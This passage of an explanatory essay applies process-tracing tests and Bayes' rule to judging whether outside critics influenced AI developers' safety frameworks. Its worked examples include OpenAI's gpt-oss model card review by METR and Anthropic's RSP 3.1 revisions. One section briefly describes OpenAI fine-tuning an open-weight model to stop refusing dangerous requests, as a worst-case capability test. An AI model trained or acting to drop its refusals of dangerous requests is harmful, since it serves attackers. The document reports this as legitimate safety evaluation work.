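In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for causal claims. They differ in how much finding a piece of evidence strengthens the claim and how much failing to find it weakens the claim. The examples below return to the invented company that replaced "periodically" with a three-month limit after a blogger objected, and they test the claim that the blogger's post contributed to the change.

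A **straw in the wind** is evidence that shifts the judgement slightly in either direction. Suppose the company published the new clause five weeks after the post. That timing is slightly more likely if the post influenced the clause, but a company that revises its framework several times a year will publish some revision soon after almost any post.

A claim must pass a **hoop test** to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. Here, the test is whether the post reached the company before managers approved the new clause. If it arrived a week after the approval, it played no part in their decision. Arriving earlier would only mildly support the claim that it influenced them, because staff also read other things that spring before the clause was approved.

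A **smoking gun** strongly supports the claim, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly. An example is a changelog in which the company says it tightened the clause in response to the post.

A **doubly decisive** test can either confirm a claim or rule it out. Suppose an investigator obtains the complete drafting record, in which staff gave a reason for every edit. The claim is almost certainly true if they gave the post as the reason for this edit, and almost certainly false if they gave another reason and never mentioned the post. Outsiders hardly ever see such a record. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evaluators in any field rarely have evidence this strong.

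Andrew Bennett and David Collier later sorted the tests by whether passing was necessary or sufficient for accepting the claim. In *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014), Bennett withdrew those terms as misleading. He argued that an investigator can never be completely certain, because some evidence is always out of reach, the measurements may contain errors, and a better explanation may exist that nobody has thought of. Even the hoop test above could mislead if the blogger emailed the argument to a friend at the company before posting it. Managers could then have approved the clause because of the blogger's argument, even if they did so before the post appeared.

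### Bayes' rule

Bennett's remedy was to replace "necessary" and "sufficient" with probabilities, using a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give it in a form that compares two explanations directly:

P(H | E, I) ÷ P(R | E, I) = [P(H | I) ÷ P(R | I)] × [P(E | H, I) ÷ P(E | R, I)]

Here H is the attribution claim, R is a rival explanation, E is the piece of evidence, and I is everything the investigator already knew. P(H | E, I) means the probability of H given E and I, and the other terms work the same way.

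The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which are how many times more probable the claim is than its rival, given the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, the same comparison before the evidence. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the rival is. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. If H and R are the only possibilities, odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x ÷ (1 + x).

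To estimate the likelihood ratio, the investigator asks how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were true, and then how surprising it would be if the rival were true. People tend to skip the second question. A critic who finds their own phrase in a framework is likely to think about how well this fits the claim that they influenced it, and much less about how often the phrase would have appeared anyway.

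The table applies this to the four tests. All the probabilities are invented.

| Test | Trace | Probability if the post contributed | Probability if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Revision soon after the post | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Post appeared before managers approved the clause | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | Company names the blogger in its changelog | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
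| Doubly decisive | Drafting record gives the post as the reason | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

The boundaries between the tests are arbitrary because each probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names. They note that Bennett's own illustration of a smoking gun has a likelihood ratio of only 4, which they consider too weak for that name. They suggest calling evidence decisive when the ratio is around 1,000. Even the drafting record in the table falls short of that. The names are still useful as a reminder that finding a trace and failing to find it can have very different weights.

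### A worked case

Suppose the blogger had asked for tests "every thirteen weeks", an odd way of saying three months, and the company's new clause uses the same phrase. H is the claim that the post helped cause the new limit, and R is the claim that it played no part. The numbers are again invented.

The investigator knows that the company tightened the clause roughly as the blogger asked, but has not yet checked the dates, the exact wording or the changelog. Companies have many reasons to tighten a clause, so the investigator sets the prior odds that the critique led to the change at 1 to 4 (a 20% probability).

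The company published the revision soon after the post. The investigator gives this timing a probability of 0.6 if the post contributed to the revision and 0.4 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds that the post contributed therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

Next comes the phrase. Even a company that acted on the post would probably have rewritten the request in its own style, so the probability of finding "thirteen weeks" is only 0.2 if the post contributed. If it did not, the company would have had to choose the same odd phrase for some other reason, and the investigator puts this at 0.04. The ratio is 5, although the phrase was improbable either way. The odds are now

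0.25 × 1.5 × 5 = 1.875

or 1.875 to 1 in favour of the claim, which is about 65%.

The investigator then opens the changelog. The company either names the blogger or does not, and the table shows both outcomes.

| Evidence | If the post contributed | If it did not | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Revision soon after the post | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
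| Unusual wording in the new clause | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 | 1.875 | 65% |
| *Either:* changelog does not name the blogger | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 57% |
| *Or:* changelog names the blogger | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 56.25 | 98% |

The ratio of 30 depends heavily on the 0.01, the chance that the company would credit a blogger whose post had played no part, perhaps out of politeness or to look responsive. If companies did this one time in ten, the ratio would fall to 3 and the final probability to 85%. Small probabilities in the "if it did not" column deserve the most thought, because they are hard to estimate and small errors in them change the ratio a lot.

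### What a missing trace means

When the company does not name the blogger, the probability falls only from 65% to 57%, because the investigator assumed that the company would leave the blogger out 70% of the time even if the post had contributed. Silence was likely whether or not the post contributed, so it is only weak evidence against a contribution. Bennett's illustration has the same asymmetry. He starts with a theory at 40% and a trace that has a probability of 0.20 if the theory is true and 0.05 if it is false. Finding the trace raises the theory's probability to 73%, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%.

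How much the company's silence counts as evidence therefore depends on how often it names the critics who influence it. The 0.3 in the worked case is an assumption. If the company named such critics only one time in twenty, its silence would leave the probability at 64%, barely below where it was, but if it named them nine times in ten, silence would reduce the probability to 16%. An investigator who wants to use a missing acknowledgement as evidence needs to find out how often the company has acknowledged other critics who clearly influenced it.

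A company can hardly credit a critic for a change it does not mention, and Zhu's figures show that developers often fail to clearly announce even changes that strengthen their safety documents. If the changelog omits the new limit, the lack of credit is even weaker evidence that the critique had no influence.

The absence of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that someone looked where the evidence would probably have been. An outsider who has found no internal email about the post has learned nothing, because an outsider would not see such an email even if it existed, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a court had ordered the company to hand over all its correspondence about the clause, and a careful search had found no reference to the post, that absence would count against the claim that the post influenced the clause.

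The same reasoning applies to rival explanations. A company that adopted the limit because of its own research might never publish that research, so the absence of published research is not strong evidence that the post led to the limit.

### Two traces from one source

The worked case multiplied the ratios for the timing and the wording. This is correct only if each new ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. For two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the combined ratio is

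[P(E₁ | H, I) ÷ P(E₁ | R, I)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H, I) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁, R, I)]

The second bracket depends on how probable E₂ is for someone who already knows E₁. Suppose a newspaper reports that the post prompted the new limit, and a member of staff says the same on social media. Taken alone, each statement might have a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the ratios gives 16, which would raise the 65% in the worked case to 97%. But if the newspaper's only source was that member of staff, we would expect the report once that person had told the story, whether or not the story was true. The second ratio is then close to 1, the combined ratio is about 4, and the probability is 88%. Bennett notes that evidence has no additional power if other evidence wholly determines it.

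Fairfield and Charman stress that a piece of evidence an investigator finds later may have influenced one found earlier. In their example, a researcher interviews an informant in December and later finds a newspaper article from May that tells the same story. The informant may have read the article, so the researcher who has heard the story should be less surprised to find it in print. They argue that looking for different types of source is good practice but does not remove the need to think about such connections.

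A news story, a newsletter and the critic's annual report to donors can easily all repeat one staff member's remark about a safety document. Counting them as three confirmations would be a serious error. Fairfield and Charman handle this kind of problem by grouping statements. In a study of a Chilean tax reform, they treated comments by the former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because the two had probably discussed the reform and come to share a view of it.

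Weak traces can add up if they are independent. Four straws in the wind with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 5, the same as the unusual phrase. Ten would have a combined ratio of about 58, more than the changelog that names the blogger. But ten facts about one revision are rarely all independent, so a total that high more likely means that the investigator has counted the same thing several times.

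### Why the rivals come first

In the worked case, R was the claim that the post played no part. Many different stories fit that claim, and the phrase "thirteen weeks" may be much more probable in some of them than in others. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. The probability of finding the glove if A is innocent therefore depends on who else might have committed the murder.

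Suppose the investigator now learns that an industry testing standard, published before the post, also uses the phrase "thirteen weeks". Assume that, if the post played no part, there is a one in five chance that the company took its limit from this standard, and that it would then have copied the phrase with a probability of 0.6. In the remaining four-fifths of cases the probability is still 0.04. The probability of the phrase if the post played no part is then

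0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.152

The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.3. With the other numbers unchanged, the claim's probability given both the timing and the wording drops from 65% to 33%. If the standard is the only rival explanation considered, the phrase is evidence against the post's influence, because it is three times as probable if the company was copying the standard. Bennett notes that evidence can fit a theory and still make it less probable, by fitting a rival better.

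The investigator should therefore list the specific rival explanations, such as a law, an incident or the company's own research, before weighing each trace. Someone who weighs the evidence first will tend to compare the claim with whichever alternative comes to mind, which is often the one the evidence contradicts. If a new rival emerges later, Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with new priors for the whole list, because adding it to the old calculation can distort the result.

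A rival explanation and the claim may also both be true. Collier (2019), in *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article*, credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive, although he had assumed in the original article that they were. For example, a law may have required some limit, while the post persuaded staff to make it three months. The investigator can still use Bayes' rule by rewriting the explanations so that only one can be true: the post alone, the law alone, both together, or neither. Evidence for the law then counts against "the post alone" but not against "both together". Many arguments over credit seem to arise because one side has proved that the law mattered and believes this disproves the critic's part.

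### The dispute over the numbers

The obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. In medicine, the probability of a positive test in a healthy patient comes from studies of many patients. No comparable data exist on how often a company would write "thirteen weeks" by chance. Bennett reports that some methodologists consider explicit calculation impractical for this reason and think it would convey false precision.

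Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They hold that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, but they treat this as an ideal and accept that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into numbers. The method is also hard to apply in full. Their appendix, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), applies it to the Chilean reform, in which a right-wing opposition agreed to abolish a tax break for wealthy shareholders. The appendix compares four explanations using six pieces of evidence, and it is longer than the article in which Fairfield originally covered this case and three others.

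They also checked their work by taking the six pieces of evidence in a different order, which should not change the result. On the first attempt, some of the combined probabilities differed by several orders of magnitude, so they adjusted the numbers in both versions until the two agreed. The check exposed errors that would probably have gone unnoticed in a purely verbal argument. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, and few people who study a safety framework will be as careful.

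Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, is more critical. She examined several claims made for the method, including that it guards against confirmation bias and that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. She found it a useful framework for research that moves back and forth between theory and evidence, but concluded that it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism*, which is much more favourable to the method. They tried to clarify what it requires when there are more than two hypotheses, and whether the hypotheses must be mutually exclusive.

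The best argument for writing the numbers down is that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence already relies on such judgements, and stating them shows where two people disagree. Suppose a sceptic thinks "thirteen weeks" is a fairly common phrase in testing schedules and would replace the 0.04 with 0.1. The ratio for the wording drops to 2, and the probability after the timing and the wording drops from 65% to 43%. The two can now look up how often other companies use the phrase, when they might otherwise have kept arguing about whether the company listens to its critics.

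The rule can also expose overconfidence. Someone who starts at 20% and feels 95% sure after seeing the timing and the wording is implicitly giving the two together a likelihood ratio of 76. The ratio in the worked case was 7.5, so they would need to explain why the evidence is about ten times stronger than that, or become less sure.

The 65% figure is still an estimate rather than a measurement. When the evidence is strong, the calculation adds little to what a reader can already see. When the evidence is mixed, as it often will be for safety documents, small changes in the inputs can reverse the conclusion. An investigator who reports a figure should at least show how it changes with a different but reasonable choice of inputs.

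### Two readers with different priors

The prior is usually the input most open to dispute. One could try to base it on how often earlier critiques had changed the company's documents, but would first have to establish those cases using the same kind of evidence. The table applies the likelihood ratios from the worked case to the priors of three readers: a sceptic who thinks companies rarely listen to bloggers, the original investigator, and a reader who starts at even odds.

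| Prior probability | After timing and wording | If the changelog does not name the blogger | If the changelog names the blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 22% | 92% |
| 20% | 65% | 57% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% | 84% | Over 99% |

If the company does not name the blogger, the sceptic ends up giving the claim a probability of 22%, and the reader who started at even odds gives it 84%. They still disagree about whether the claim is probably true, even though they have seen the same evidence and given each piece the same weight. If the company does name the blogger, all three readers end up above 90%. Fairfield and Charman found a more extreme version of this convergence in the Chilean case. They gave an imaginary sceptic a prior of 0.0003% for Fairfield's explanation, and their likelihoods raised it to 97% after four of the six pieces of evidence.

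When the evidence is weaker, Fairfield and Charman suggest that an investigator can report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. In the worked case with a silent changelog, the combined ratio is about 5.3. The sceptic and the more sympathetic reader can agree that the evidence favours the blogger's claim by roughly five to one, even though they disagree about whether to believe the claim.

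## Citations, acknowledgements and lists of adopted recommendations

The invented company in the last section either named the blogger in its changelog or didn't, but real developers have more ways of giving credit. A developer may list the recommendations it accepted and refused, cite someone beside the clause it changed, mention unnamed "readers", or thank outside experts in general. Sometimes it gives no credit, and the only sign of a critic's influence is wording that the critique and the new text share.

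The table ranks these traces from strongest to weakest.

| Trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of recommendations adopted and refused | Which requests the developer considered, and which ones it claims to have acted on | Whether it would have made the changes anyway |
| Named citation at the changed clause | Where an idea, standard or phrase came from | Whether the person cited asked for the change |
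| Unnamed acknowledgement of a specific change | That someone's comment drew attention to the clause | Who commented, and what they asked for |
| General note of thanks | That the developer consulted outsiders | Which changes they affected, if any |
| Shared wording | That the critique and the new text may be connected | Who copied whom, or whether both copied a third text |

The order holds for typical cases, but a long, peculiar phrase shared by both texts can be better evidence than a vague note of thanks. The first four traces also depend on what the developer chooses to publish, and a developer has more reason to name a respected reviewer than a hostile campaigner.

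### OpenAI's gpt-oss review

The best-documented case is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It covers two "open-weight" models, released in August 2025, that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it cannot add safeguards to such models or withdraw them after release. An attacker could train them further, either to stop them refusing dangerous requests or to make them better at dangerous tasks. To find out how far an attacker could get, OpenAI did this itself with the larger model and tested whether the result reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards.

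Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise this method. It gave them an early draft of the paper describing the method, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial on an older model. They also had a one-hour session with the paper's authors.

According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the models. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. A developer that asks only for suggestions it can carry out in three weeks is likely to adopt a fair number of them, so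 the adoption rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a more demanding request.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's score on this one test might therefore determine whether OpenAI classed the model as High.

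| Urgent request from METR | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly | Corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, re-ran all the models, and added a new test of the same skill |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plot how biology and cyber scores rise with more attempts | Published plots, though METR found them for only one test |
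| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Defined these assumptions in the paper and left cost estimates for later |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results before and after training the model not to refuse |
| Publish clear criteria for "High", and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds, but published no criteria |

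METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them.

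OpenAI lists this request among the recommendations it implemented and says that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". It also claims to have provided plots for both biology and cyber tests. A reader who saw only OpenAI's list would think better of its response than METR did. An itemised list is much more useful when the reviewer publishes one too.

The request that OpenAI met least fully concerned how it decides that a model has crossed one of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, and this was also the request closest to the framework itself. The other five changed the experiments and how OpenAI reported them. There is therefore strong evidence that outside critics affected the model card, but that evidence does not extend to any commitment in the framework.

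### Counting the adopted recommendations

METR reports that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. But the rows of METR's table add up to eight: five of seven on drawing out capabilities, two of six on extra tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on mitigations. The published card gives no separate figure for METR. In it, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers combined, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

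The request for clear criteria most likely accounts for the difference. METR left it out of its total because OpenAI had only partially addressed it, while OpenAI counted it as done, which would turn eight into nine. Alternatively, METR may have taken its figure from the "9 of 12", which covers every reviewer's urgent requests. Neither organisation explains the difference.

The other totals are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But if METR made six of the 12 urgent ones, the other two must have made six, which is more than their total. Both counts could be right if OpenAI merged overlapping requests and another reviewer marked something as urgent that METR had not. OpenAI's list of adopted recommendations also has ten entries rather than 11, perhaps because one entry combines two requests.

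A count of adopted recommendations depends on how each side divides the recommendations and what it accepts as adoption. This makes "9 of 17" a poor measure of METR's success rate, but it casts little doubt on whether the review had an effect.

### What OpenAI refused

OpenAI gives public reasons for three refusals, all of requests that a reviewer had marked as urgent.

A reviewer wanted OpenAI to use "best-of-N" in every test, letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. OpenAI answered that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little benefit from re-running everything.

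OpenAI also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. The reviewer had objected that the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations but said that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

The third request was to calculate how much an open model could help an attacker by answering prompts that a closed model refuses. OpenAI said its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in tasks used for testing, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

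These three probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR says that OpenAI at least partially addressed all six of its urgent requests. The card does not attribute any recommendation to a particular reviewer, so a reader has to guess. OpenAI also updated an out-of-date virology test, and SecureBio is the obvious candidate for having recommended that change because it supplied the test's questions.

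A list of adopted recommendations is more credible when it also includes refusals. A company that listed only the advice it took could have picked the requests that matched its existing plans. Giving reasons for refusals is some evidence that staff considered the requests one by one. This evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published reasons for more than three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on. OpenAI told METR why it refused METR's recommendations, but METR's account does not include the reasons.

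### Whether OpenAI would have made the changes anyway

Even a good list does not establish that the changes depended on the reviewers. For example, OpenAI added a new test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used in the laboratory, then wrote three questions about each. Independent experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a human baseline. That is a lot of work for 14 business days, so OpenAI may well have started on the test before METR asked for more checks. In that case, the review might have affected how OpenAI used the test but not whether it existed.

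The assumptions about low-resource attackers are a better candidate for a change prompted by the critique. METR read a draft, asked OpenAI to clarify them, and then found them defined in the published paper. Such a definition takes an afternoon to write, so the short deadline is no reason to think that OpenAI had begun earlier. OpenAI might still have added it without prompting, since early drafts often have gaps that their authors mean to fill.

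Both organisations also had something to gain from a review that looked successful. METR relied on OpenAI for some of its information about what OpenAI had adopted, and OpenAI approved the text of METR's account. However, METR itself checked the published paper, and it reported that OpenAI had left about half of METR's recommendations unimplemented and had still not published its criteria. METR would have had little reason to report this if it wanted to exaggerate its influence.

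Together, the two accounts make it very likely that METR helped cause at least some of the changes. For any single change, it is safer to say that OpenAI made it after METR asked for it than because METR asked for it.

### The draft that METR could not discuss

For one of its requests, METR had evidence that would have helped to show whether OpenAI changed the paper in response. METR says in a footnote that its account of OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR says that it did not change any of its conclusions.

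Readers therefore know that the draft differed from the paper in some way that METR thought relevant, but not how. OpenAI might have added an explanation because METR asked for one, or it might equally have removed something. The published paper is consistent with both possibilities, which would lead to opposite conclusions about the effect of METR's request.

Drafts are the evidence outsiders most need, because any claim that a critique changed a text depends on what the text said before. For a framework with several versions, the previous version partly substitutes for a draft. A new model card or paper has no previous version, so only the company and its reviewers have the earlier text. Drafts can also show that wording predates a critique, or that the company planned to weaken the text and then decided against it.

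Companies have some good reasons for keeping drafts private. Staff may write less frankly if they expect strangers to read every version, and a draft about biological risks may contain details that nobody should publish. But these reasons are weaker for a few sentences about how a company classifies its own models. A reviewer could ask at the outset for permission to quote only the passages it comments on, as they read before and after revision. METR's published list of urgent requests already shows readers what METR asked for, but not the text it was criticising.

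METR's footnote is still worth having. If METR had removed the comparison without mentioning it, readers would not have known that such evidence existed.

### Names beside a clause

A named citation at the changed clause would be nearly as good evidence as an itemised list of adopted recommendations if the developer wrote something like "we set this limit after X objected that the old wording was too vague". Most citations are less informative. Anthropic says in versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its RSP that certain models would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. This identifies the source of the standard, but it is not evidence that RAND criticised an earlier version or asked Anthropic to adopt the level. A company may cite a respected authority for a decision it had already made for other reasons.

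Anthropic's framework seems to credit named critics rarely. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers all six versions up to that point and names no outside critic beside any change. The reasons it gives are mostly things the company learned. For instance, Anthropic explains that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones. Anthropic's silence about a particular critic is therefore very weak evidence that the critique had no effect.

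### The unnamed readers of RSP 3.1

Anthropic came closer to crediting its critics when it issued version 3.1 on April 2, 2026, five weeks after the rewritten version 3.0. On its RSP updates page, Anthropic wrote that "readers noted two areas" where it could make the language clearer: the threshold for automated AI research and the company's freedom to pause.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed the research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic explained that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and that it had meant the rate of improvement.

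In version 3.1, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress.

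In the new text, Anthropic did more than choose between two readings. A model now crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress and could plausibly attribute much of the doubling to automation. The baseline has also changed, from the rate of progress in 2018–2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

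Anthropic published two descriptions of this revision, and they differ. On the web page, Anthropic says neither update significantly changes the substance of the policy, and it credits readers with noticing the problem. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic also describes the changes as mostly clarifications, but says the new threshold involves "some substantive changes". It attributes these to "further discussion" and does not mention readers. The changelog lists a third change, to how the company uses internal feedback on risk reports.

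The two descriptions are compatible. Readers may have pointed out the ambiguity, and staff may then have discussed it and written their own solution. If so, the readers prompted the discussion, but the evidence does not show that they supplied the clause's wording or asked for a second way to cross the threshold.

The update on pausing was simpler. In version 3.1, Anthropic says its commitments do not prevent it from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy does not cover. According to the web page, this was already true, and version 3.1 only makes it clearer.

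### Who the readers might have been

Some public objections roughly match the clarification about pausing. The closest one with a date is in GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, which was online by March 17, before the clarification. GovAI wrote in a footnote that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet the commitments it had made regardless of what competitors do. But Anthropic mainly clarified that it could pause, rather than whether it would.

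thezvi made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the policy no longer included the mechanisms for keeping a pause possible, and worried that Anthropic would not even consider one. He treats version 3.0 as the current policy, so he probably wrote before April 2. Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing fits this worry fairly well, but it does not include the hard commitment he asked for to keep the physical ability to pause. Other people made related points in online discussions of version 3.0.

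The threshold has no such match. GovAI quoted the phrase about compressing two years of progress and did not object to it. thezvi took it to mean "a 100% speedup" and compared it with estimates he got from AI models, such as 9% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% from GPT-5.4-Pro. A "speedup" could refer to either progress or productivity, so someone at Anthropic who read his post might have noticed the ambiguity, but he did not point it out himself. He complained that the threshold was too high and wanted a lower one added.

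This evidence is not enough to identify any one critic. The word "readers" could include people who commented privately and Anthropic's own employees, whose comments would not be outside critiques. The acknowledgement makes it more likely that any given person who raised the pause question had some effect, but that applies to both GovAI and thezvi, so it gives no reason to credit one over the other.

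GovAI could fairly say that it raised a related question in public before Anthropic clarified the policy, and that Anthropic credits readers with prompting the clarification. The evidence does not establish that GovAI caused the clarification. Anthropic could settle the matter by naming the readers, if they agreed.

Some changes in version 3.1 have no acknowledgement. In version 3.0, Anthropic said that a risk report would cover an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Version 3.1 instead compares the internal model with models covered in a previous risk report. Neither of Anthropic's descriptions mentions this edit specifically, so anyone who had asked for it would have received no credit.

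### General thanks

OpenAI gave vaguer credit in April 2025, when it said version 2 of its Preparedness Framework drew partly on "insights from external experts". The phrase is some evidence that OpenAI consulted people outside the company, but it does not connect any expert to any clause. It applies equally to every change in that revision, including the loosened promise on outside access, which external experts are unlikely to have requested.

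Naming the person or group helps a little, because it confirms that they had a chance to influence the document. When Anthropic released RSP 1.0 in 2023, it thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for its part in developing the approach. That is good evidence of where the framework came from, but not that a critique changed it, because there was no earlier version to revise. For version 2.0, Anthropic says in the changelog that "safety case methodologies" inspired its new process for judging whether its safeguards were adequate. This credits an engineering practice rather than a person or group, and many people outside the company had recommended that practice to AI developers.

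A developer would probably thank a well-known reviewer whether or not it had followed the reviewer's advice. A general note of thanks is therefore very weak evidence that the critique led to a particular change, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Shared wording

When the developer gives no credit, an investigator can still compare the text of the critique with that of the safety document. Researchers have used this method to find state bills that copy "model bills" (templates written by interest groups) and passages in laws that came from lobbyists' submissions.

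A basic text-matching program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, perhaps five at a time, and looks for runs that appear in both. A better program lines up whole passages and subtracts points for each word inserted, deleted or replaced, so it still finds a copied sentence after light editing. The investigator then discards phrases common throughout the collection, such as standard legal wording, and reads the remaining matches.

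Comparing two documents is often enough to trace the influence of a model bill, because a legislator who copies a template may reproduce several paragraphs of it. Studies of lobbying usually require three documents: the draft law, the submission and the final law. Wording that appears in the submission and the final law, but not in the draft, may have come from the submission. For a safety framework, the equivalent documents are the old version, the critique and the new version.

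The main error is to overlook a source that both texts copied. For example, Anthropic uses the phrase "dramatic acceleration" in RSP 3.1's new threshold. The version 3.0 definition did not contain this phrase, but GovAI's March analysis did. An investigator who compared only these three texts might conclude that Anthropic took the phrase from GovAI.

GovAI was quoting an older version of the RSP. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post about version 2.0, records that Anthropic had already defined this threshold in 2024 as the ability to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". That definition also had two parts, and the other part concerned models that could do the work of human researchers. Acceleration was measured by whether one year would bring as much growth in "effective training compute" as two average previous years. Version 3.0 cut this down to a short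 phrase about AI progress, which seems to have created the ambiguity that readers noticed. Much of the structure and some of the wording of version 3.1 could therefore have come from Anthropic's own earlier documents.

This error is especially easy to make with critiques, because critics quote the documents they criticise. The investigator should remove those quotations before comparing the texts. The investigator should also search for the shared wording in the developer's earlier versions and in any laws, standards and other companies' frameworks that both writers could have read. Sometimes the critic has copied the developer, as when a reviewer sees a confidential draft and repeats its language in public before the company publishes it.

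Text comparison also misses a lot of influence. OpenAI met METR's requests mostly by running new experiments, adding data and drawing graphs, and a program that looked for shared phrases would find very little of this. A company that agrees with an objection will also often fix the problem in its own words, so a lack of shared wording is weak evidence against a critic's claim to have influenced the document.

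A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared apt phrase. Two competent writers may both arrive at "double the rate of progress" because it is the natural way to say it. They are far less likely to give the same wrong date for a study, or misquote a law in the same way, unless one copied the other or both copied someone else.

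## Timing, and what staff say about the reasons

When a critique and a new clause share a phrase, dates can show which came first and rule out the critic's influence if the critique came too late. But outsiders usually know only when the company published the clause, and the drafters may have finished it weeks earlier. Outsiders mostly rely on staff to tell them when the drafters made the decision and why.

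### Order and delay

A critique has to reach the drafters before they settle the text, which for the RSP happens some time before publication. According to an Anthropic spokesperson in Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is supposed to hold the company accountable. Outsiders don't know how long this takes. A critique published three days before a new version probably came too late to influence it, even if the new version includes a matching change.

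A gap of a few weeks is more plausible, but it is weaker evidence if the company revises the document often. Anthropic published version 2.0 of the RSP 392 days after version 1.0. A critique that appeared on a random day in that period had a 43 ÷ 392, or 11%, chance of being followed by a new version within 43 days. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, Anthropic published five versions, never more than 43 days apart, so for a critique that appeared in that period, the chance was 100%.

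Suppose that a critique that prompts a revision has a 60% chance of doing so within 43 days (an invented figure). In the earlier period, a new version within 43 days would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.11, or about 5.5. In the later period the ratio would be 1, because a new version was coming anyway. So if a critic from spring 2026 points out that Anthropic revised the policy "just weeks later", that timing is not evidence that the critique prompted the revision. A change to the particular clause they had criticised might be.

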